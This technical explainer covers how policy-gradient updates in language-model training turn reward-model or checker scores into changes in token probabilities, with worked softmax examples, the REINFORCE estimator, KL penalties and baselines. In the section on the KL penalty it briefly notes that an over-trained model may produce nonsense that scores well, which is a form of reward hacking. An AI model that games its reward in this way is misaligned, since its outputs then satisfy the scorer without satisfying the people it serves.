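# How policy-gradient updates turn reward-model scores into changes in action probabilities

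## The policy, the reward model and the training step

A policy-gradient update is one step in training a model on its own outputs. The model generates an output partly at random, and a person or program scores it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make that output more or less likely. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns from rewards for its actions without being shown the right answer. Developers of language models use it late in training to fit a model to human preferences and to make it better at problems with checkable answers.

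A policy-gradient update often has roughly the effect one would expect, raising the probability of outputs that scored well and lowering the probability of the rest. But it can also leave the probability of a well-scored output unchanged or reduce it, mostly because of how the update is calculated.

### One prompt through the loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" as an example. Suppose a language model generates four different responses, because it picks each next piece of text at random according to its probabilities. Two end in 77, which is correct, one in 75 and one in 78. A checking program extracts the final answers and assigns 1 to the correct responses and 0 to the others. The training program uses the four responses and their scores to compute a small change to the model's parameters,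 then applies it. When the changed model receives the same prompt again, its chance of reaching 77 may be different.

Lambert describes the training of reasoning models as essentially repeating a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions and taking steps toward the correct answers, using the same questions each time. A real run processes many prompts in each batch and goes through thousands of batches or more.

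The standard terms are older than language models. The policy is the model, treated as a probability distribution over actions given an input. An action is whatever the policy samples and the scorer scores, and the reward is that score. Training is on-policy if the samples come from the same policy that the update will change.

The loop rarely starts from a raw model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes what became the standard order. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate example responses, using about 13,000 prompts, then trained a scoring model on 33,000 prompts, and finally ran the loop on 31,000 prompts. The last set had no human labels, since the model wrote the responses and the scoring model scored them. Recipes have since become more complex. According to Lambert, some 2026 models begin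 as several specialists, each with its own reinforcement learning, which the developers then merge into one.

### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and it can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

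π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. With three actions and logits of 0.916, 0.405 and 0, the exponentials are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. They add up to 5, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential would grow by the same factor. Raising only the second logit by 0.1 increases that action's probability from 0.300 to 0.321 and lowers the other two to 0.485 and 0.194. An action's probability can therefore fall even when its own logit stays the same.

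A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) writes the policy in this form. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.27. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and 200 tokens at 0.9 each give about 7 in 10 billion. Partly for this reason, the calculations use the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. The 200-token response has a log-probability of about −21.

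A whole response can be treated as a single action because it has a single probability. Each token can also be treated as an action, as is usually done in the widely used algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). *Back to Basics* (2024) argues against treating tokens this way, because the reward model scores only the finished response and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, since each chosen token is simply added to the context. Responding to a prompt is then a single decision, which reinforcement learning calls a bandit problem. The argument is weaker for models that use tools, because search results or program output that the model does not choose enter the text partway through.

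### Where the scores come from

A short program can score answers to a question like the one about primes. Developers train a reward model on human judgments for requests that no such program can score, such as explaining opportunity cost or summarizing a post.

The simplest method would be to have people rate each response, but ratings are expensive and slow to collect, and the same person may rate the same response differently on another day (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Asking which of two responses is better avoids some of this inconsistency because labelers don't have to keep to a fixed scale. In the InstructGPT work, labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers who produced that training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

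To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that outputs logits over the vocabulary, and put in a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They then assume that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends on the difference between the two numbers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

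Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means about 73% of judgments should favor the first response. Training the reward model minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores toward the labeler's order.

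This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 predict the same preference as scores of 101.5 and 100.5. The zero point is therefore a convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their reward model's outputs after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT developers did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Because each comparison is between responses to one prompt, the constant could also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is thus poor evidence that the first response is better.

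The size of the unit is somewhat less arbitrary, because the difference between two responses' scores is supposed to equal the log odds that one is preferred to the other. In practice, some reward models spread their scores more widely than others. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that researchers commonly normalize the scores to compensate.

A checker's reward means the same thing on every prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the usual rule, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It also reports that rewards for following a set format made no significant difference to performance. For code, the checker can run the program against unit tests (known inputs with known outputs) and assign 1 only if all of them pass, though some set-ups give partial credit. When every reward is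 0 or 1, the average reward is the share of correct responses. These rewards are coarse, since a solution with one slip at the end and a page of gibberish both get 0.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

A reward model outputs a number for any string of tokens, including strings unlike anything in its training data. Hanada warns that with too much reinforcement learning a model may end up producing nonsense that scores well. The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the current policy and a reference policy. The reference, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

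KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Stiennon and colleagues put the penalty into the reward itself, response by response:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With β at 0.1, a response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference policy loses 0.069 from its reward, and one that has become half as probable gains 0.069. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this term. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

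GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, originally included the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent work that leaves it out, including the reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models.

### How a score reaches the parameters

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average of the rewards with each response weighted by its probability:

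J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which J would rise if that parameter went up a little. A gradient step changes all the parameters at once, from θ to θ + α∇J, where α is the step size, or learning rate. α has to be small because the gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, and the slope changes as they move.

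When a model learns from example texts, the training program can compute this gradient directly, because the loss depends smoothly on the probabilities, the probabilities on the logits, and the logits on the parameters. That doesn't work here, because the policy has to pick actual tokens before anything can be scored. After a tiny change to the parameters, the sampler outputs either the same token or a different one, with no slope in between. A unit test has no useful slope either, since it returns 1 or 0. A reward model is a neural network, so it does have slopes, but they can't be followed back through the tokens to the policy, because a token can't be changed by a small amount and still be text.

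The expected reward changes smoothly with θ, but computing it exactly would require scoring every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

There is still one smooth link between a sampled response and the parameters, namely the probability that the policy gave to it. The training program can compute the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and multiply it by a number that depends on the score. Lambert writes the general shape as

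Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where s is the input, a the action and Ψ the weight. A positive weight makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, at least if nothing else is in the batch. In the plainest version the weight is the reward. More common is the advantage, the reward measured against an average. Hanada compares the procedure with ordinary training on example texts. The gradient is the same, except that the model wrote the examples and each one counts in proportion to its reward.

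The score does not indicate what was good about a response. When the whole response is treated as one action, every token gets the same weight in the update, so a comma counts as much as the decisive step of a solution. Finer distinctions can only come from comparing many samples.

### A policy with three actions

The smallest case that shows the difficulties has one prompt and three possible responses. Each response has its own logit, taken from the softmax calculation above, and changing one logit does not affect the other two. This is a tabular softmax policy, which Razin and colleagues also use for some of the proofs in their 2025 paper. Real language models share parameters among all responses, which causes problems that the tabular policy leaves out.

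| Action | Logit | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.916 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.405 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an expected reward of 0.45. If the policy put all its probability on the second action, it would average 0.9. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first action to the second would raise the average to 0.52. This shift would put the policy at a KL divergence of about 0.026 from its start, so with β at 0.1 the penalty would subtract less than 0.003 from the gain of 0.07. At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so the expected penalty and its gradient are both zero, and the arithmetic can omit the KL term for now.

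The training program, though, has no such table. It receives rewards only for the actions that the policy samples. Half the time, a single draw gives the first action, the worst of the three. Its reward of 0.2 is positive, so using the reward directly as a weight would make the worst action more likely. Do updates of this kind make the second action, the best one, more likely?

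## The score-function estimator

On average, the updates make the second action more likely, although in this example most updates from a single sampled response make it less likely. Both results come from one formula, which expresses the gradient of the expected reward as an average over sampled responses. A training program can estimate that average from a few samples, so it doesn't have to score every possible response.

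### Deriving the estimator

The expected reward is J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y). The rewards don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do:

∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

This line is no use for training yet. It still runs over every response, and it isn't an average, because the terms lack the probabilities that would weight them. The derivative of a logarithm supplies those. It equals the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore

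∇π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

Putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

where E stands for the average over responses sampled from the policy. Each term now carries the probability of its response, which is how often the policy produces it. The program can sample N responses, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and take the mean.

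We can check the middle step with the three-action policy. Increasing the second logit by 0.1 raised that action's probability from 0.300 to 0.321, a rate of about 0.21 per unit of logit. Its log-probability therefore rises at a rate of about 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7.

Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which is unrelated to a reward model's score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing stable nuclear reactors. Other fields call it the likelihood-ratio method or REINFORCE.

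### What the derivation requires

The first line moves the gradient inside the sum. A language model with a limit on response length has a finite number of possible responses, and the gradient of a finite sum is the sum of the gradients, so each probability only needs to have a gradient. For infinitely many outcomes, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists the conditions: the probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, the product of reward and probability must have a finite total and a derivative, and some function with a finite total must bound the terms.

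The set of possible outcomes also has to stay the same as the parameters change. Suppose a program picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function estimator gives −1/2. The estimator accounts for the falling density of the existing values as θ grows, but not for the new values that become possible at the upper end. Softmax avoids the problem because every token has a positive probability whatever the logits are.

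The third requirement is that the reward not depend on θ. The KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues put into the reward doesn't meet this requirement, since it contains log π_θ. But differentiating the penalty only adds −β E[∇log π_θ], which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. The program can therefore treat the penalty as a fixed number, like the rest of the reward.

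The derivation never differentiates the reward, which appears only as a number that multiplies the score function. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that neither the reward nor the sample has to be differentiable, so the method works for discrete samples and for discontinuous rewards, such as the result of a unit test.

### Williams's rule and his theorem

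The computer scientist Ronald Williams gave the method its usual name in reinforcement learning. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks with random outputs and rules that change each parameter w by

Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂log π(a|s)/∂w

REINFORCE stands for "reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility". The nonnegative factor α is the step size. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline b, which is 0 when the program uses raw scores. The characteristic eligibility is one entry of the score function, the derivative of the sampled action's log-probability with respect to w. If a parameter has no influence on that probability, its eligibility is zero and the update doesn't change it, regardless of the reward.

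Williams's Theorem 1 relates the average update, taken over everything the policy might sample, to the gradient of the expected reward. Each is a list of numbers with one entry per parameter. Their inner product, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. Williams proved that it is never negative. If every α is positive, it is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all parameters share one α, the average update is exactly α times the gradient.

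The proof follows from the derivation above. Averaged over samples, each parameter changes by its α times its own entry in the gradient. The inner product of this average update with the gradient is therefore a sum of squared gradient entries, each multiplied by a nonnegative α.

The theorem covers only the direction of the average update. A single update can point the other way, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens. A large step in a good direction can also overshoot. The theorem also requires that α not depend on what the policy has just sampled. It therefore doesn't strictly cover Adam, a common optimizer for language models, which rescales each parameter's step using recent gradients, including the current one.

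### One sample from a softmax policy

For a softmax policy with one logit per action, the score function takes a simple form. The log-probability of action a is

log π(a) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

The first term rises at a rate of 1 with z_a and doesn't depend on the other logits. The second term rises with any z_b at the rate exp(z_b) / Σ_c exp(z_c), which is π(b). After the policy samples action a, each logit therefore changes by

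Δz_b = α r(a) (1[b = a] − π(b))

where 1[b = a] is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. The changes always add up to zero.

The running example has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. A step size of 1 is far too large for a real model but keeps the arithmetic readable. If the policy samples the first action, which has the lowest reward, the first logit changes by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, the second by 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 and the third by 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. The first action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.538, while the probability of the second, which has the highest reward, falls from 0.3 to 0.275. The policy's expected reward drops from 0.45 to 0.430.

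| Action sampled | Chance | Change in first logit | Change in second logit | Change in third logit | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.430 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.45 | +0.63 | −0.18 | 0.608 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.32 | 0.454 |
| Average over draws | | −0.125 | +0.135 | −0.010 | 0.488 |

Sampling the third action also lowers the best action's probability, to 0.280. So seven in ten single-sample updates make the best action less likely, and half of all updates lower the expected reward. The average update is still the exact gradient, by Williams's theorem. The update's inner product with that gradient is −0.020 when the first action is sampled, 0.143 for the second and 0.006 for the third. The average, weighted by each action's probability of being sampled, is 0.034.

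Averaging eight samples before each update drops the chance that the best action is missing from the batch to 0.7⁸, or about 6%, though its logit still falls in those batches.

### Why the average comes out right

All three rewards are positive, so each update raises the logit of the sampled action. The first action's logit still falls on average, because sampling either of the other actions lowers it by more than sampling the first action raises it. It rises by 0.1 when the policy samples the first action (probability 0.5), falls by 0.45 when it samples the second (probability 0.3), and falls by 0.2 when it samples the third (probability 0.2). The expected change is therefore 0.05 − 0.135 − 0.04 = −0.125.

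The same bookkeeping works for any action. Action a gains r(a)(1 − π(a)) with probability π(a), and loses r(b)π(a) whenever the policy samples some other action b. Adding these up gives

average Δz_a = α π(a) [r(a) − J]

so a logit rises on average only if its action's reward is above the policy's expected reward, here 0.45. Nobody subtracted 0.45 from anything. The comparison comes from the softmax, in which every action pushed up pushes the others down. If all three rewards were 1, each draw would still move the logits, but the average change would be zero.

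The score-function estimator uses ∇log π = ∇π / π, which divides the gradient of an action's probability by the probability itself. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) note in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that this division corrects for the policy sampling common actions more often, which would otherwise favor them.

For example, a policy might choose between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0.5 and 1. Without the division by π, the update r∇π would on average raise the first action's logit by 0.0315 and lower the second's by the same amount, moving the policy toward the worse action. With the division, drawing the common action raises its logit by only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while drawing the rare one raises its logit by 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. On average, the update then lowers the common action's logit by 0.045 and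 raises the rare one's by the same amount.

### Where repeated updates end up

Even if updates point in the right direction on average, a long run of them may not end at the best action. Williams had no general result on this, but he pointed to a discouraging example in a related rule, linear reward-inaction. With two actions, this rule directly changes the probability p of one of them, by α r (1 − p) when that action is drawn and by −α r p when the other is drawn. It always settles on a single action, and there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one, even though its average update favors the better one. Williams compared it to a random walk that drifts toward one barrier but sometimes ends at the other. He expected a two-action unit trained on raw positive rewards to behave the same way.

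*Small steps no more* (2025) analyzes the raw-score update in the table for softmax policies with a finite number of actions and bounded rewards. It proves that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same mean reward.

The reason is the factor 1 − π(a), which makes each further draw of an action move the logits less as that action approaches certainty. Even an unbroken run of such draws can't shrink the combined probability of the other actions faster than roughly 1/t, where t counts the updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy eventually samples something else. Under linear reward-inaction with a fixed reward, each repeated draw cuts the probability of the other actions by a fixed fraction, which is fast enough that the policy can get stuck on one action.

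The theorem applies only in the limit, though, and many early draws of a bad action can make convergence very slow. It also assumes a separate logit for each action. Language models are trained for a limited number of updates and share parameters among all responses, so the theorem provides little assurance about their training.

### One score for every token

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is a sum as well:

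∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t are the tokens before it. Multiplying the left side by the reward multiplies every term on the right by the same amount, so every token gets the same weight. Williams's second theorem extends the guarantee on the average update to this case, where a network runs for several time steps and receives one reward at the end. In simulations he found this version especially slow, which didn't surprise him because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

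Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts. Suppose the three-token response with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9. If the logits at each position were free parameters, a step size of 1 would raise the sampled tokens' logits by 0.36, 0.45 and 0.09. The logit of a token that the policy was already almost certain to choose barely changes. In a real model, an update adjusts the shared network rather than each logit separately, but near-certain tokens still contribute small gradients.

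*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) treats the uniform weight as a failure of credit assignment. The weight does misassign credit within a single response, but the errors tend to cancel over many responses.

Suppose a response has two tokens, with two equally likely options at each position, and earns a reward of 1 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. A successful response raises the logit of its first token by 0.5, even though that token has no effect on the reward. Responses that start with the other token succeed just as often, and when they succeed, they lower that logit by 0.5, so its average change is zero. The second position has separate logits for each first token, and in both cases the right token's logit rises by 0.125 on average across all responses.

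This is a simple case of Sutton and colleagues' policy gradient theorem. In the average update, each token is weighted by the expected reward after choosing it, averaged over all possible continuations of the response. Mishra and colleagues are therefore right about individual samples, and much of the undeserved credit remains when there are only a few responses per prompt, but this credit is noise that more samples reduce.

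### The same update on a given text

Hanada's comparison with supervised fine-tuning, or training on example texts, also holds for the logits. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a policy gradient with every weight set to 1, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the logits as the current probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the given token's probability. A step that lowers this loss is the softmax update above with r(a) set to 1.

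Fine-tuning on the second action of the running example would change the logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2 at each step. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the second action and 0 for the others makes the same change, but only when the policy samples that action, which is 30% of the time. Its average update is therefore −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06.

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write fine-tuning as an on-policy update with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an extra weight of 1/π(y|x). The weight is 1/0.3 in the example and 1,000 for a text with probability 0.001. They blame this weight for fine-tuned models' tendency to generalize poorly, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability.

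They tested the change by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, on 100,000 worked problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the new token weights. The gain fits their explanation, but small weights on unlikely tokens could also help simply by keeping the model closer to where it started.

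## Baselines and advantages

In the three-action example, drawing the worst action makes it more likely, because its reward of 0.2 is positive. Such errors cancel over many draws, but a training program can avoid most of them by subtracting a baseline, the b in Williams's rule, from the reward before it computes the update.

### Why the average update stays the same

With a baseline, each sampled response contributes (r(x, y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x) to the update. On average, this differs from the update without a baseline by b times the average score function, which is zero, as in the case of the KL penalty:

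E[∇log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

For the second logit in the example, the score function is 0.7 when the policy draws the second action (probability 0.3) and −0.3 when it draws another (probability 0.7), so its average is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. Baselines of 0.45, −1 and 1,000 therefore all give the same average update, though the individual updates differ greatly.

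The proof moves b outside the sum, which only works if b is the same for every action. Williams therefore requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the parameters and the input. It can still depend on the prompt, the current parameters and earlier rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that when each token counts as an action, the baseline can also depend on the tokens before it. It cannot depend on the token itself.

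Subtracting each response's own reward would give every response a weight of 0 and never change the policy. A length penalty isn't a baseline either, because it varies between responses. It changes the reward, and therefore what the policy learns.

Suppose the program subtracts 0.45, the policy's expected reward, from each reward. The worst action then has a weight of 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. With a step size of 1, drawing it changes the logits by −0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, instead of the 0.10, −0.06 and −0.04 without a baseline. The update now lowers the worst action's probability instead of raising it.

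| Action sampled | Chance | Weight | Change in first logit | Change in second logit | Change in third logit | Best action's probability afterwards | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | +0.075 | +0.050 | 0.332 | 0.475 |
| Second | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.225 | +0.315 | −0.090 | 0.414 | 0.527 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.025 | +0.015 | −0.040 | 0.302 | 0.449 |
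| Average over draws | | 0 | −0.125 | +0.135 | −0.010 | 0.350 | 0.485 |

The average logit changes are the same as before, but the best action now gains probability in every draw, whereas without the baseline it lost probability in seven draws out of ten. Drawing the third action still lowers the expected reward slightly, from 0.450 to 0.449. That action's logit falls, as it should, but the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the worst action's logit rises most.

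### The advantage

The weights in the table are advantages. An action's advantage is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward on the same input. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, use the standard notation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the policy takes action a on input s and then continues as usual. V(s), the value of the input, is the expected reward before the policy has chosen an action. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), and its average under the policy's probabilities is always zero. When an action is a whole response with a fixed score r(a), Q is that score and V is the expected reward J, so the advantage is r(a) − J. The average change in a logit, given earlier as α π(a) [r(a) − J], is therefore α π(a) A(a), with s omitted.

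An action's advantage changes with the policy even when its reward doesn't. The third action in the example has a reward of 0.4 and an advantage of −0.05. If the policy instead chose the worst action 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, its expected reward would be 0.245 and the third action's advantage would be +0.155. As a policy improves, V rises, and a response's advantage may fall from positive to negative.

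A token's advantage measures how much choosing it changes the expected reward. In the earlier two-token example, only the second token affects the reward. The expected reward is 0.5 before the first token is chosen and stays 0.5 whichever one is chosen, so either first token has an advantage of 0. The right second token has an advantage of 0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.5.

### Running averages and value models

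A training program doesn't know V and has to estimate it. Williams describes a running average that moves a fraction γ of the way toward each new reward:

b_t = γ r_{t−1} + (1 − γ) b_{t−1}

With γ at 0.1, a reward of 0.9 raises the baseline from 0.45 to 0.495 for the next reward. The formula leaves out the current reward, so it satisfies the independence condition. Williams had no mathematical basis for preferring one baseline to another, but he reported a general belief that comparing rewards with such an average improves performance.

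A single running average works better as a baseline for one prompt than for a batch of different prompts. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 10%, and the running average is 0.5. A wrong answer to the hard problem gets a weight of −0.5, although its advantage is only −0.1. Reward models make this worse because the zero point of their scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Williams suggested making the average depend on the input.

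PPO estimates the baseline with a second neural network, the value model. It predicts the reward the finished response will receive from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Training reduces the gap between these predictions and the actual rewards. Such methods are called actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor and the value model as the critic.

A value model can also give each token its own advantage. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how PPO combines rewards and predictions through generalized advantage estimation. At one end of the method's range, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made before the token. At the other end, it is the prediction after the token minus the prediction before it, except that for the last token the actual reward replaces the prediction after it. In the two-token example,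 a perfect value model would predict 0.5 both before and after the first token. If the response then earned 1, the second calculation would give advantages of 0 and 0.5, so the irrelevant first token would get no credit.

These differences can bias the average update, because the prediction made after a token depends on that token and may be wrong. Errors in the prediction made before the token only add noise, so that prediction is a valid baseline even if it is badly wrong.

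The value model also has to be trained and run alongside the policy, which Hao and colleagues consider a substantial burden. Li and colleagues say value models are notoriously hard to train for language models, partly because the vocabulary is so large. Several newer methods don't use a value model. ReMax, for example, uses as the baseline the reward of the response the model produces when it always chooses the most probable token. GRPO and leave-one-out methods use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

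### The minimum-variance baseline

The variance of a gradient estimate is its average squared distance from the true gradient. For a single sampled response, it is

Var = E[‖∇log π‖² (r − b)²] − ‖∇J‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The last term doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives the baseline with the lowest variance:

b* = E[‖∇log π‖² r] / E[‖∇log π‖²]

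The variance-minimizing baseline, b*, is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with a large score function. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) credits the formula to Weaver and Tao (2001) and shows that b* equals the plain average reward when rewards are uncorrelated with the squared size of the score function.

In the running example, the squared sizes are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. They are larger for rarer actions, and the most common action happens to be the worst, so b* is 0.527, somewhat above the average reward of 0.45. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the exact cost of using any other baseline:

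extra variance = E[‖∇log π‖²] (b − b*)²

In this example, a baseline b gives a variance 0.62 (b − 0.527)² above the minimum. The variance is 0.195 without a baseline, 0.026 with the average reward and 0.022 with b*. The average reward therefore removes 87% of the variance, and b*, the best possible baseline, removes 89%.

For a language model, computing b* requires the size of the gradient for each response separately. *DORA* (2026) writes b* as the average reward plus a correction, which it describes as generally impractical to compute. Hao and colleagues approximate b* by assuming that every token contributes about equally to the squared size of the gradient, so each response's reward is weighted by its length. Suppose three wrong responses, with reward 0, have 100 tokens each and one correct response, with reward 1, has 500. The plain average is 0.25, but the length-weighted average is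 500/800, or 0.625.

In a comparison of this baseline with GRPO on math problems, both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and sampled eight responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 68.5% with this baseline and 68.0% with GRPO, and on the 2025 problems it was 50.0% and 50.2%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a 2025 problem was right was 85.3% with this baseline and 81.3% with GRPO, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this gap is about one problem. Only GRPO also divides its advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

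Equal contributions are also a rough assumption, since near-certain tokens produce small gradients. Li and colleagues estimate each token's contribution from the model's output probabilities as

1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the squared size of the score function with respect to the logits, and it gives the 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98 above. They compute a separate baseline for each token position, weighting each response by what its tokens have contributed so far. In training on Qwen3-8B-Base, the size of the gradient surged and scores collapsed under the other baselines they compared, while their own run stayed stable. With four responses per prompt, their method matched the performance of groups of 32. This is stronger evidence that gradient noise matters in language-model training.

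### Equal variance, opposite effects

The extra variance depends on the squared distance from b*, so two baselines equally far above and below b* give the same variance. In the running example, baselines of 0 and 1.055 give updates with the same average and the same variance. But with a baseline of 0, every draw raises the logit of the sampled action, while with a baseline of 1.055, which is above all the rewards, every draw lowers it, even when the policy has sampled the best action.

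Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied whether the choice of baseline matters over a long run. They call a low baseline committal because it makes the action the policy just sampled more likely, whether good or bad, so the policy tends to repeat it. A high baseline, which they call non-committal, usually makes the sampled action less likely. This slows convergence but makes it harder for the policy to get stuck.

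Most of their experiments use the natural policy gradient. The ordinary gradient measures step size by the change in the parameters, but the same change can have very different effects on the policy. Raising a logit by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525 and one of 0.999 to only about 0.9991. The natural gradient measures step size by how much the policy's distribution changes. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇log π ∇log πᵀ], which describes how sensitive the distribution is to changes in each combination of parameters.

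For a tabular softmax policy, the result is simple. Only the sampled action's logit needs to change:

Δz_a = α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

F has no inverse here because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so the formula gives one of many equivalent solutions.

Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the policy samples an action. On average, each logit changes by α (r(a) − b), so the logit of a good action with a probability of 0.001 rises as fast as that of an equally rewarded action with a probability of 0.5. The ordinary average change, α π(a) A(a), is tiny for rare actions. With exact averages, the natural gradient would shrink the gap to the best policy exponentially in the number of updates t, while the ordinary gradient would shrink it at a rate of roughly 1/t.

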